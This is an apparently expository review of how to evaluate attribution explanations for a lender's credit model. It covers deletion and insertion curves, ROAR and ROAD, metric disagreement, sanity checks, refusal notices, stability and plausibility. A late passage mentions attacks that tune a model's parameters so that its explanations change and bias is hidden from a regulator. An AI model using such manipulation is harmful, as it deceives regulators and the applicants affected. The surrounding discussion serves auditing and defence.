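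They propose using the model to define what counts as empty. An optimisation procedure adjusts an image until the activity in the model's penultimate layer is as close to zero as possible. To keep the image fairly natural, the procedure sets the strength of its fine and coarse patterns to the dataset average and adjusts only how they line up. Each model gets its own image, which is used for every input. This image gave a better trade-off than the other values.

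This replacement value has several limits. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may not find the best image. Pasting a patch of that image into a photograph still breaks up the photograph. Two models will have different replacement values, which makes their scores hard to compare. The experiments covered only image models, and a credit model built from decision trees has no penultimate layer to set to zero. A better trade-off is also not evidence that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct.

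### Correlated features

Filling each gap with something realistic keeps the input realistic, but it can leave in the information the classifier relies on. Picard and colleagues illustrate this problem with a well-known case in which a classifier separates wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If the snow is removed, a generative model will fill the gap with more snow, based on the rest of the photograph.

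Loan files have the same problem, because their features are correlated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of an "absent" feature. The evaluator can replace the feature with values from a reference group, ignoring the rest of the file (the marginal meaning), or with values that are likely given the remaining features (the conditional meaning). The two match only when the features are independent.

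Suppose each file records an applicant's annual income and average monthly bank deposits, which are strongly correlated. The model uses income but not deposits. For one well-paid applicant, income adds 3 more points to the score than it does for the average applicant.

With marginal removal, the lender gives this applicant an average income but leaves the large deposits in place. The score falls by 3, which is correct for this model. But few real applicants have an average income and such large deposits, and a model that used both features might respond to that combination in ways it never would in normal use.

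With conditional removal, the lender replaces the missing income with an estimate based on the deposits. The estimate is close to the real income, so the score barely changes and income looks unimportant. Insertion can also credit the wrong feature. If the lender starts from an average file, restores the deposits first, and fills in an income to match, the score rises by almost 3. An attribution that ranks deposits first then gets nearly full credit, even though the model never uses them.

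This could be a serious mistake for a regulator. Where postcode and ethnicity are correlated, conditional removal could make a model appear to use ethnicity when it uses only postcode, or the reverse. Both may be grounds for concern, but they need different fixes. Marginal removal is better for finding out which inputs the model itself uses, provided the lender checks how unrealistic the altered files are. The lender can also replace closely related features as a group, which avoids most of the impossible files but doesn't show the separate effect of each feature in the group.

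### Retraining the model, and what came after

An earlier way to deal with strange inputs was to train a model on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). It replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new model from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If accuracy falls even though the new model has trained on such images, the missing pixels probably carried information that the rest of the image lacked.

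There is good evidence that testing explanations by removing features without retraining the model is misleading. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of images correctly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but a model retrained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from unfamiliar inputs, not from lost information.

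They also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking looked good. With ROAR, accuracy held until all 12 useless features had been removed.

On three image datasets, several popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better under ROAR than a random ranking. Only two approaches, which combine many noisy versions of an attribution, clearly beat it. The test required a lot of computation because Hooker and colleagues trained five new models for each method at each level of removal.

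Because of retraining, ROAR also tests a different model from the one the attribution explains. If the lender removed income and retrained, the new model would learn to use bank deposits instead. Its accuracy would hardly fall, and income would look unimportant even if the deployed model depended on it. Hooker and colleagues recognised both limits and recommended testing several levels of removal, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last of a set of redundant features is removed.

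In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found a less obvious fault in ROAR. Suppose a model classifies images by whether an object is on the left or right. A good attribution marks the object, and ROAR blanks it out. But the retrained model can still infer the answer from the position of the blank patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

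This leak was large on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. A classifier that saw only which pixels an attribution had marked, and not their colours, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full images.

Their remedy, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), makes removed pixels hard to see by filling each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. Rong and colleagues then compared two versions of the test, one removing the most important pixels first and the other the least important. With a fixed replacement value and retraining, the two versions' rankings of eight attribution methods were unrelated (correlation −0.01). With ROAD's filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. ROAD could therefore skip retraining, which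 cut the running time to under 1% of ROAR's.

However, ROAD doesn't transfer to the lender's data. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD's filling relies on the properties of images. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, but there is no reason for an applicant's income to be similar to the value in the next column.

ROAD left another bias in place. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attributions before testing them. Blurring uses no knowledge of the model, so it can't add information about the model. But in 81 comparisons across three image datasets, it improved the ROAR score 76 times and the ROAD score 78 times.

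The shape of the removed area explains much of this. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when a single random rectangle of the same total area was removed. Neither removal depended on the model, but a rectangle can hide a whole bird. ROAR therefore favours smooth, blocky attributions, while deletion without retraining favoured scattered pixels in Wang and Wang's experiments, so changing the test can reverse the bias without removing it.

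Song and colleagues also show that ROAR can reward explanations that reflect the data rather than the model. If one feature fully determines the label, an explanation that always names that feature gets the best possible score, even when the model relies on something else. At the lender, a fixed list of well-known causes of default could score well under ROAR for the same reason. Song and colleagues advise reporting how blurry each attribution is alongside its score, but they don't recommend abandoning either test.

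### Explanations built to score well

Several groups now produce explanations by optimising the insertion and deletion curves directly. Schinagl and colleagues train a neural network to produce attributions that do well on both. Rankings change in jumps, which gives training no useful gradient, so they use soft rankings, in which a pixel can be partly in the top group. They also rank whole regions during training and vary the grid that defines them, partly to limit "pixel-level shortcut artifacts". Otherwise, the network could learn pixel patterns that change the score without showing what the model normally relies on.

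In *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) search for a small set of image regions that together maximise the model's response. In one example, a model that answers questions about images had wrongly said "yes". Starting from these regions raised the explanation's insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train an explainer called Ra-NEM on the curves and test it on four image classifiers. It had the highest average score, measured as insertion minus deletion, and came first on three of the four. On VGG16 it came fifth. They also varied the replacement value for one classifier:

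| Replacement value | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients | Ra-NEM's lead over RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 | 0.163 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 | 0.063 |

Ra-NEM scores best in every row, although its lead over RISE is much smaller with blur than with zero. This is less reassuring than it looks, because noise, zero and blur are the three kinds of replacement used to train Ra-NEM. A replacement value not used in training would be a harder test.

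Møller and colleagues defend optimising the curves directly. They argue that the field already treats them as important measures of faithfulness, and that optimising them means finding the features that best preserve the model's output for any given number of features. That is a reasonable goal, and when someone wants such a subset, optimising for it is better than relying on a rule of thumb.

Once a method has been trained on a metric, a high score mainly shows that the training worked. The score is no longer independent evidence of faithfulness, and the method can exploit any bias in the metric. A milder version of this problem affects methods that use the same operation as the metric. The language-model paper notes that a method that zeroes features should in theory set the upper limit on deletion and insertion performance when these metrics measure changes in probability. This holds only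 if the features' effects are additive, because both metrics involve removing several features together.

An explanation optimised for a removal test therefore needs evidence from other tests. Møller and colleagues checked that Ra-NEM's attributions change when they randomise the model's weights, which rules out an explainer that only outlines the main object. Gu and colleagues used their selected regions to correct wrong answers, and a single change to the image corrected 94% of cases for one model and 96% for another. This is closer to a real use, though it still depends on how the model responds to altered images. Synthetic data with known feature importance would provide another independent test.

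Ten features give only 1,024 combinations of kept and replaced features, so the lender can score them all for each applicant and find the order with the smallest deletion area. That order gets the best possible score by definition, but only for the replacement value the lender chose, so a top score proves little.

### Checks before trusting a score

Most of these checks need only a few more runs of the model:

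1. Use several replacement values, and choose them before seeing any results. For loan files, these could be a typical approved applicant's values, the average over all applicants, and values drawn from real files. At least one should be new to any method that was trained on the curves.
2. Run the model on an input made entirely of replacement values. If it confidently approves or refuses this "empty" applicant, the value carries information.
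3. Include a random ranking, repeated many times. In the worked example, random orders average 16 when removal means zero and 32 when it means lowering a feature by one unit. Ranking by weight times input scores 11 in the first case, which is clearly better than chance, but 31 in the second, which is barely better.
4. Include a ranking that ignores the model. Hooker and colleagues used a filter that finds edges in images. The lender could use one fixed order for every applicant, based on how strongly each feature predicts default. An attribution method that can't beat this order may be describing lending in general.
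5. Remove the least important features first as well as the most important, and see whether the same method wins.
6. Measure how far each altered input is from the nearest real one, and how much of the area comes from the strangest.
7. Replace strongly correlated features both separately and as a group.
8. For images, blur the attributions and score them again. If the blurred versions do better, the metric is probably rewarding their shape.

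If one method does best under every sensible replacement value and clearly beats both control rankings, the lender has a fair reason to prefer it. If which method does best depends on the replacement value, averaging the results would hide the disagreement. The lender should instead use the replacement value that fits the question its explanation has to answer. For a refusal notice, that means deciding which applicants to compare the refused one with.

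## Choosing between faithfulness metrics that disagree

Deletion and insertion score a ranking of all the features, but a refusal notice names only a few factors. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020 for rationales taken from text, can score a short list directly. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests the sizes of attributions, which deletion and insertion don't measure. The same explanation can score well on one of these three metrics and badly on another.

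Shanklin and colleagues define them as follows, where *s*(*x*) is the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of approval, and *R* is the rationale:

Comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

Sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(only *R*)

Infidelity = E[(*φ*·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²]

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the lender removes the rationale, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the lender removes everything else. Despite the name, a lower sufficiency score is better, because a smaller fall means the rationale comes closer to being enough on its own.

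In the third formula, *φ* is the list of attributions and *I* is a random change to the input. The product *φ*·*I* multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and adds the results. This gives the predicted fall in the score, and the square brackets hold the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better.

### The best score and the worst for one rationale

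Suppose a model gives an approval score of 0.9 if an applicant's income or savings are high, and 0.2 if neither is. One applicant has high income and high savings, and the lender gives "income" as the rationale for approval.

- Sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which is ideal, because a high income is enough on its own.
- Comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, the worst possible for this model, because the savings keep the score up when the income is removed.

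Both results are correct, since a high income is enough for this approval but isn't necessary. If the model required both features, the results would reverse. "Income" would then score 0.7 on both metrics, which is the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency.

Naming both features gives ideal scores on both metrics for either model. But longer rationales tend to score better anyway, and a rationale that names the whole file always has a sufficiency of 0, so the lender should compare rationales of equal length. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does this for explanations that name single pieces of text, interactions between pieces, or longer spans. It adjusts how many explanations it uses so that every method alters the same amount of text, and it includes a random selection of the same size.

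Infidelity also depends on which changes the lender tries. Suppose the lender counts a high value as 1 and a removed one as 0. If it removes only one feature at a time, the model's score never falls, so attributions of 0 for both features get a perfect infidelity of 0. Attributions of 0.35 each, which split the total effect equally, get 0.12. If the lender also removes both features together, as often as it removes each one alone, the equal attributions get 0.08 and the zeros get 0.16, so the ranking reverses.

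Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three metrics can disagree about which explanation is better. They construct a model with four features and a score of 20, then compare three attributions, using the top two features of each as its rationale:

| Attributions | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
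| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Features 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each metric picks a different winner. The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

### How far metrics agree in practice

Contrived models show that metrics can disagree, but they don't show how often this happens. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) ran an early test using reliability statistics from psychological testing. They scored four attribution methods and an edge detector, which ignores the model, on 10,000 small images, then checked whether a metric ranked the methods in the same order for each image. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. The highest value was 0.48, and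 researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable.

Different metrics also agreed poorly with each other. Removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave opposite overall rankings of the explanation methods. The edge detector did well when the least important pixels were removed first, because it gives low importance to large areas of plain colour, and replacing these with an average colour removes little information.

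The experiment used one model, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration of what can go wrong. Some of the disagreement between images may also reflect real differences between the methods, because one could explain frogs better and another trucks. Either way, the lender can't assume that the method with the best average gives the best explanation for a particular applicant.

Recent results are more mixed. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky et al., 2026) tested 13 explanation methods on models that read documents such as forms and receipts, using eight datasets. Several metrics ranked the methods similarly, including sufficiency, two metrics based on removal curves, and faithfulness correlation, which measures whether groups of features with larger attributions cause larger changes in the score. But infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of the others. Infidelity gave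 almost every method nearly the same score. Monotonicity can only be 0 or 1, and it was usually 0 because a little noise is enough to make it 0.

The agreement is encouraging, but some of it may come from shared procedure. The metrics that agreed used the same replacement values and grouped features the same way, whereas infidelity added noise to the input.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) provides the closest evidence to the lender's case, using 13 tabular datasets. Its metric measures how well predictions rebuilt from an explanation match the model's. When four explanation methods were ranked for the same model and data, this metric's rankings had a rank correlation of 0.45 with those from faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with those from infidelity. Pooling all models and datasets changed these figures to 0.63 and 0.12. The unpooled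 figures matter more to a lender choosing a method for one model, and they are low enough that the metrics will often rank different methods first.

### Damaging explanations on purpose

Metrics sometimes disagree because one of them doesn't work. One way to check a metric is to damage an explanation and see whether its score gets worse. Selbæk and Hammer turned each explanation into curves showing how a feature's effect varies with its value. They then added noise to the curves or shuffled them, so that an income of $90,000 might get the effect that belongs to $28,000. The table shows how often each metric gave the intact explanation the better score, where 50% is chance.

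| Metric | Mild noise | Heavy noise | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Rebuilt predictions | 93% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Maximum sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 96% | 35% |

Infidelity usually gave the shuffled explanations better scores. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that its scores depended mostly on the sizes of the effects, which shuffling leaves unchanged. This result and infidelity's near-constant scores in *DocXEval* are together a good reason not to use it with default settings. But both studies changed inputs by adding random noise, so the lender would need to check separately a version that swaps in an approved applicant's values.

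Passing this test doesn't show that a metric measures faithfulness. Maximum sensitivity did well even though it measures a kind of stability, namely how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. This is probably because noise and shuffling make the curves jagged, so a smooth but wrong explanation might still get a good score. Selbæk and Hammer also acknowledge that damaging the curves may favor their own metric, which is computed from curves.

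The lender can run a simple version by swapping attributions between applicants. If a metric doesn't usually give applicants' own attributions a better score than the swapped ones, it can't support claims about individual notices. This is a harder test than using random numbers, because the swapped attributions are realistic.

The lender could also use a model simple enough to read. The 2022 review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* describes a "white box check", which applies an explanation method to such a model and compares the result with how the model is known to work. To test a metric, the lender could write one correct and several incorrect explanations of a small scorecard and see whether the correct one scores best. Selbæk and Hammer cite research in which several popular metrics failed to recover the correct scores even on transparent models.

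### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a different kind of test, in which they replaced a model's learned weights with random ones and checked whether the explanations changed. If an attribution method gives the same explanation for a trained model and a random one, it can't be describing what the model learned. Some popular methods failed this test, and the researchers compared those methods to edge detection.

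Researchers still broadly accept the principle, but they dispute what a failure means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can cause a failure. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, attributions for both a trained and a random network may highlight it, because there is nothing else to highlight. They designed tasks in which the correct explanation would differ from a random network's, such as detecting an added shape while ignoring the digit. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed on these tasks. They conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

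Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. The usual test compares explanations before and after the model is randomised, and counts low similarity as a pass. Random noise therefore scores very well, because two samples of noise are never alike. The test also starts by randomising the layers nearest the output, which leaves the earlier layers intact. If those earlier layers ignore a patch of grass, a faithful explanation should give the grass a low attribution both before and after randomisation. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than three gradient-based methods on the randomisation test, but clearly better on a test that covered parts of the image and tracked the model's score.

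Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. One averages the explanations of 50 slightly altered copies of each input, which reduces noise before the comparison. This slightly narrowed the gap between the best and worst methods, from about 0.50 to 0.46 on one network. The other randomises the whole model and measures the relative rise in the explanation's complexity:

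(complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

A pure-noise explanation is equally complex before and after the model is randomized, so it should score about 0 and no longer looks good. But this version assumes that explanations should become more complex when the model is randomized, which may not hold for every explanation method. No explanation method did best across all the datasets and models.

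The result can still depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and compared the attributions before and after. For one method, the rank correlation was about 1.00, which suggests that nothing had changed, but a measure of visual similarity gave about 0.5. The paper treats the test as a supplementary diagnostic, which seems right.

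The same idea can test a metric. The lender can keep its attributions fixed and score them against a different model, trained on the same files with the repayment outcomes shuffled. It should first check that the two models' outputs differ. The attributions don't describe the new model, so a faithfulness metric should give them a worse score. This test also works for decision trees, which have no weights to randomise.

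### The choices inside a metric

Even sound metrics can disagree, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do about income and savings. Shanklin and colleagues explain why by rewriting eight metrics in a common form. The metrics can differ in which comparisons count, which model response is favourable, and how to combine the results.

| Metric | Comparisons | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
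| Comprehensiveness | The file without the rationale | A large fall | None (one comparison) |
| Sufficiency | The file with only the rationale | A small fall | None (one comparison) |
| Removal curve | The file without its top one, two, three or more features | Large falls | Average |
| Infidelity | The file after random changes | The fall that the attributions predict | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | The file after replacing random groups of features | Larger falls for groups with larger attributions | Correlation |

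A metric's definition determines what it can detect. For example, doubling every attribution leaves faithfulness correlation unchanged but usually changes infidelity. The scale of the attributions matters to a developer who uses them to predict changes in the model's score, but not to an applicant who sees only a list of reasons.

### The reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues apply this scheme to US refusal notices, called adverse action notices. Their example is a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. The procedure groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then splits the difference in scores among the factors as SHAP does, averaging each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change from the reference's values to the applicant's. The notice names the factors with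 the largest shares.

Nair and colleagues proposed a method for selecting reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues derived a metric that ranks notices of a given length in the same order as that method. The metric replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values. A notice scores well if the risk score tends to fall further when more of its named factors are replaced, as measured by a weighted correlation across the groups.

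The law gives some support for choosing a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice has to explain why the lender refused the application when it approved others, and applicants can learn most from seeing where they fell short of the standard. One example in the official interpretation of the rules compares an applicant with those at or just above the passing score. Another uses the average of all applicants, so a reference near the threshold isn't required.

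The choice can change the main reason. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to the risk score for every 10-point drop in credit score and 0.05 for every $1,000 drop in income. An applicant has a credit score of 580 and an income of $28,000.

| Reference | Effect of credit score | Effect of income | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold (640, $34,000) | 0.6 | 0.3 | Credit score |
| Strong applicant (700, $60,000) | 1.2 | 1.6 | Income |

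Nair and colleagues' procedure allows either kind of reference, but their illustration uses a strong profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature.

The law doesn't settle how to treat factors that act together. In the earlier example, the applicant's delinquency adds 3 to the risk score, recent inquiries add 2.5, and a short credit history and heavy credit use add 4 only in combination. The reference applicant has none of these factors. The table compares four possible notices by their comprehensiveness and sufficiency, both measured on the risk score.

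| Notice | Average share | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | **2.75** | 5.5 | **4** |
| Delinquency, credit use | 2.5 | **7** | 6.5 |
| Inquiries, credit use | 2.25 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Short history, credit use | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |

Nair and colleagues' procedure and sufficiency both choose delinquency and inquiries. Comprehensiveness chooses delinquency and credit use, because correcting those two entries would lower the score most. (Short history would do equally well in place of credit use.)

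Dividing up the joint effect avoids counting it twice, which is a reasonable aim. But creditors need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the rules give no particular reason to rank factors by their shares. One purpose of the notices is to help people correct errors and improve their applications, which favours comprehensiveness. Another is to discourage discrimination by making creditors state their real grounds. The rules also forbid leaving out a principal reason.

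Removing factors one at a time risks breaking the rule against omissions, because it can miss both factors when either alone would trigger a penalty. Testing factors in groups avoids this and also helps when features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful to one model, stable across equally good models, and free of ties. Averaging over many models gives stable rankings with ties, but a notice has to describe the model that made the decision. The lender could instead treat closely related features as one factor, as Nair and colleagues do.

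These considerations suggest different metrics for the lender's compliance and accountability goals:

- **Helping applicants correct their records:** Use comprehensiveness with a reference near the threshold, and compare only notices of the same length.
- **Checking that a notice omits nothing important:** Use sufficiency as well. If the model would approve a file that kept only the named factors and took everything else from the reference, those factors weren't enough to cause the refusal.
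- **Investigating possible discrimination:** Replace postcode and other possible stand-ins for ethnicity both separately and together, and check whether the decision changes. A high average score across applicants isn't enough here, because it could hide serious failures for a few.

For each metric, the lender should record the comparisons, the favourable response and the method of combination, with a reason for each choice. Where the law leaves a choice open, the lender should also report whether another reasonable choice would change the notice. The regulator can then challenge specific choices.

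### Poor measurement, different questions or a vague goal

Metrics may disagree because some of them measure badly, because they measure different things, or because faithfulness is too vague to be a goal.

Poor measurement causes some of the disagreement. We learn little about an explanation from a monotonicity score that is almost always 0, and infidelity scores shouldn't be better for shuffled explanations than for the originals. But better measurement wouldn't remove all the disagreement. In the income and savings example, comprehensiveness and sufficiency conflict even though we know exactly how the model responds to every input.

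Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics they study mostly address different questions. All eight use the model's scores to evaluate an explanation, but they are based on different interpretations of what the explanation means. Their argument best explains the income and savings case. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several metrics and reporting any disagreements between them, which is sensible for comparing methods in general. But a lender writing a notice still has to decide which question the notice should answer.

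The argument has a gap. Shanklin and colleagues consider only metrics that compare a model's scores on different inputs, so it's unsurprising that these share a standard of accuracy. Two models might both approve anyone with high income or high savings, but one checks income first and looks at savings only if income is low, while the other checks savings first and looks at income only if savings are low. Their scores are always identical, so no metric of this kind can distinguish them. But when an applicant has both, an explanation that cites income is correct only for the first model, because the second never checked income. If faithfulness means matching the model's internal steps, none of the eight metrics measures it directly. This could matter for the US rule that a notice must describe the factors "actually considered".

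Some researchers are more pessimistic. Shanklin and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg, who call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They also cite research on one class of neural networks that casts doubt on whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal. The criticism is fair when a lender promises only that its explanations will be "faithful", because some metric will probably support the promise. It applies much less to a specific claim, such as "correcting the two factors in this notice would lower the applicant's risk score more than correcting any other two". That claim is either true or false for a given model and reference, and with ten factors the lender can check all 45 pairs.

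## Scoring simplicity, stability, plausibility and cost

A refusal notice can list the right factors but be too long to read, or list different factors when the lender runs the same file again. People therefore score other properties alongside faithfulness, and sometimes instead of it. The review *Unifying VXAI* sorted metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. The table shows how many groups measure each property, with a few groups counted under two properties.

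| Property | Groups of metrics |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 18 |
| Plausibility | 12 |
| Stability (similar inputs get similar explanations) | 6 |
| Simplicity | 5 |
| Repeatability (the same input always gets the same explanation) | 2 |
| Coverage (every input gets an explanation) | 2 |
| Cost | 1 |

Faithfulness has 18 groups of metrics partly because nobody agrees on how to measure it, while cost needs only one because researchers can measure it with a clock. So having many metrics for a property doesn't necessarily mean that researchers measure it well.

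Few of these metrics come with a threshold for a good score. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) reviewed 15 earlier surveys and found no threshold for any criterion. A lender can therefore learn that one notice is simpler than another, but not whether either is simple enough. *Unifying VXAI* suggests comparing scores with those of random or naive explanations. This works well for faithfulness, but a naive explanation can get a perfect score on simplicity, stability and cost.

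### Simplicity

The easiest measure of simplicity is the number of features an explanation names. An attribution usually gives every feature some score, so counting requires a cut-off below which a feature doesn't count. Entropy avoids the cut-off by measuring how evenly the attribution is spread:

Entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is one feature's share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, and the sum runs over all the features. Lower entropy means a simpler explanation. The applicant with the $28,000 income had attributions of −0.35, −0.25, −0.15 and +0.10, so the shares are 41%, 29%, 18% and 12%, and the entropy is 1.28. The entropy would be 1.39 if the four shares were equal and 0 if one feature had all the attribution.

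The two measures can rank explanations differently. If one feature has 97% of the attribution and three others have 1% each, the count is 4 and the entropy is 0.17. If two features split the attribution equally, the count falls to 2 but the entropy rises to 0.69. In tests on models that read documents, Saifullah and colleagues found only moderate agreement (correlations of about 0.54 to 0.66) between entropy and two other simplicity metrics computed from the attributions alone.

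All of these metrics favour short explanations even when the model uses many features. Suppose the lender's model gives ten features equal weight. An accurate attribution has an entropy of 2.30, while an explanation that names only the credit score gets the best possible score of 0. The lender can also reduce the count from four to one by relabelling four entries as "credit record", but then the applicant no longer knows which entry to check.

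Effective complexity is the smallest number of top-ranked features that the lender must keep for the model's output to stay close to the original. It is harder to game because computing it involves running the model, so naming one feature doesn't help if the output depends on ten. But a model that uses ten features will get a poor score however well the lender explains it, so the metric partly measures the model rather than the explanation. Saifullah and colleagues found that effective complexity barely agreed with the other three.

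How much simplicity matters depends on the audience. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, contrast a loan applicant, who needs a fairly short list of changes that would work, with a scientist looking for discoveries, who may study a long list and would rather see some false leads than miss a real one. The lender's developers are more like the scientist when they look for faults. Subhash and colleagues also warn that entropy may not match what people find complex. A notice with five everyday terms may well be easier to follow than one with two technical terms, but only a test with readers can show whether it is.

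### Stability

People tend to assume that an explanation for one case also applies to very similar cases. An applicant whose income rises by $10 would be surprised to get entirely different reasons for a second refusal. The standard metric, maximum sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation that a small change in the input can cause:

Maximum sensitivity = max ‖*E*(*x*′) − *E*(*x*)‖, over every *x*′ within a distance *r* of *x*

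*E*(*x*) is the list of attributions for file *x*, and the double bars measure the distance between two such lists. Subhash and colleagues also describe a version that divides each change in the explanation by the size of the change in the input, and another that averages over random changes. A lower score is better for all three.

Suppose the lender's model subtracts 0.25 from the approval score if income is below $28,500 and otherwise ignores income. A faithful attribution for income is then −0.25 below that threshold and 0 above it. The lender varies each applicant's income by up to $1,000 in either direction and changes nothing else in the application.

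| Metric | Faithful, income $28,000 | Faithful, income $28,490 | Same explanation for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0** |
| Largest change per $1,000 | 0.5 | 25 | **0** |
| Average change | 0.06 | 0.12 | **0** |

An explanation that never changes gets a perfect score on every version, while the faithful one loses points because the model changes abruptly. The second version penalizes the faithful explanation most for the applicant earning $28,490, who has the most to gain from learning that another $10 would help. Subhash and colleagues point out more generally that limiting this ratio makes explanations insensitive to small changes in the input, including those that change the prediction. They recommend making explanations as stable as possible only within a constraint on faithfulness.

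Instability is a better sign of a fault when the explanation changes but the model's output doesn't. This often happens with gradient-based attributions. Gradients measure how steeply the output changes at one point, and they can be much noisier than the output. Averaging the explanations of nearby inputs can then improve both stability and faithfulness. To find such faults, the lender can restrict the test to altered files whose scores stay almost the same, as some metrics in *Unifying VXAI* do.

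The fixed explanation would still pass, so the lender needs a second check to catch it. Löfström and colleagues list a criterion called separability, which requires different cases to get different explanations. The lender could count how many pairs of refused applicants receive different reasons, and a fixed notice would score zero. A low count is a useful warning, but the lender shouldn't try to maximize the count, because two people refused for the same reason should get the same notice, and reasons drawn at random would score very well.

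Repeatability is a stricter and simpler test. Some attribution methods sample random combinations of features, so a second run on the same file can produce different reasons. The lender could run each of 100 files 20 times and count how often the notice changes. The file and the model stay the same between runs, so any change comes from the explanation method.

None of these tests would reveal deliberate manipulation of the model. *Unifying VXAI* describes attacks that adjust a model's parameters to change its explanations while barely changing its predictions, which could hide bias from a regulator. The altered model's explanations might still be perfectly stable, because the tests would only compare them with each other.

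### Plausibility

Plausibility metrics compare an explanation with the reasons people would give. For images, people outline the object in question, and researchers check whether the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside the outline, or how far the highlighted region overlaps with it. The usual overlap score also works for a list of features:

Overlap = features in both lists ÷ features in either list

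Scoring plausibility can serve the goal of acceptance, since officers and applicants may dismiss reasons that make no sense to them. But a false explanation can get the highest score. For example, experienced loan officers might read a refused application and mark credit score and income as the grounds for refusal, when the model relied mostly on postcode and less on credit score.

| Explanation | Overlap with the officers' reasons | True of the model? |
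|---|---|---|
| Postcode, credit score | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 | Yes |
| Credit score, income | 2 ÷ 2 = **1** | No |

The true explanation also fails the simpler check, because its top feature isn't one the officers marked. If the lender chose an explanation method by its overlap score, it would therefore pick the one that conceals the lender's use of postcode. This can happen without anyone intending it. If postcode and income are correlated, some attribution methods will attribute part of postcode's effect to income, and the explanation will look more sensible to every reader.

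*Unifying VXAI* cites earlier work on this problem, which showed that truthful explanations of a model that uses the wrong evidence get low scores. It treats agreement with human annotations as a measure of plausibility, not faithfulness. Comparing explanations with a supposedly correct answer is still the most common approach in the review. Of the 119 publications that did this, 69 took the answer from human annotations and 50 used synthetic data. An explanation that always highlights the centre of a photograph can also score well against human annotations, because the main object is often there.

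The review recommends scoring only cases where the model's prediction is correct and confident. This removes some errors, but it would keep a case where the model uses an applicant's postcode to predict a default correctly and confidently. In that case, the truthful explanation would still score worse.

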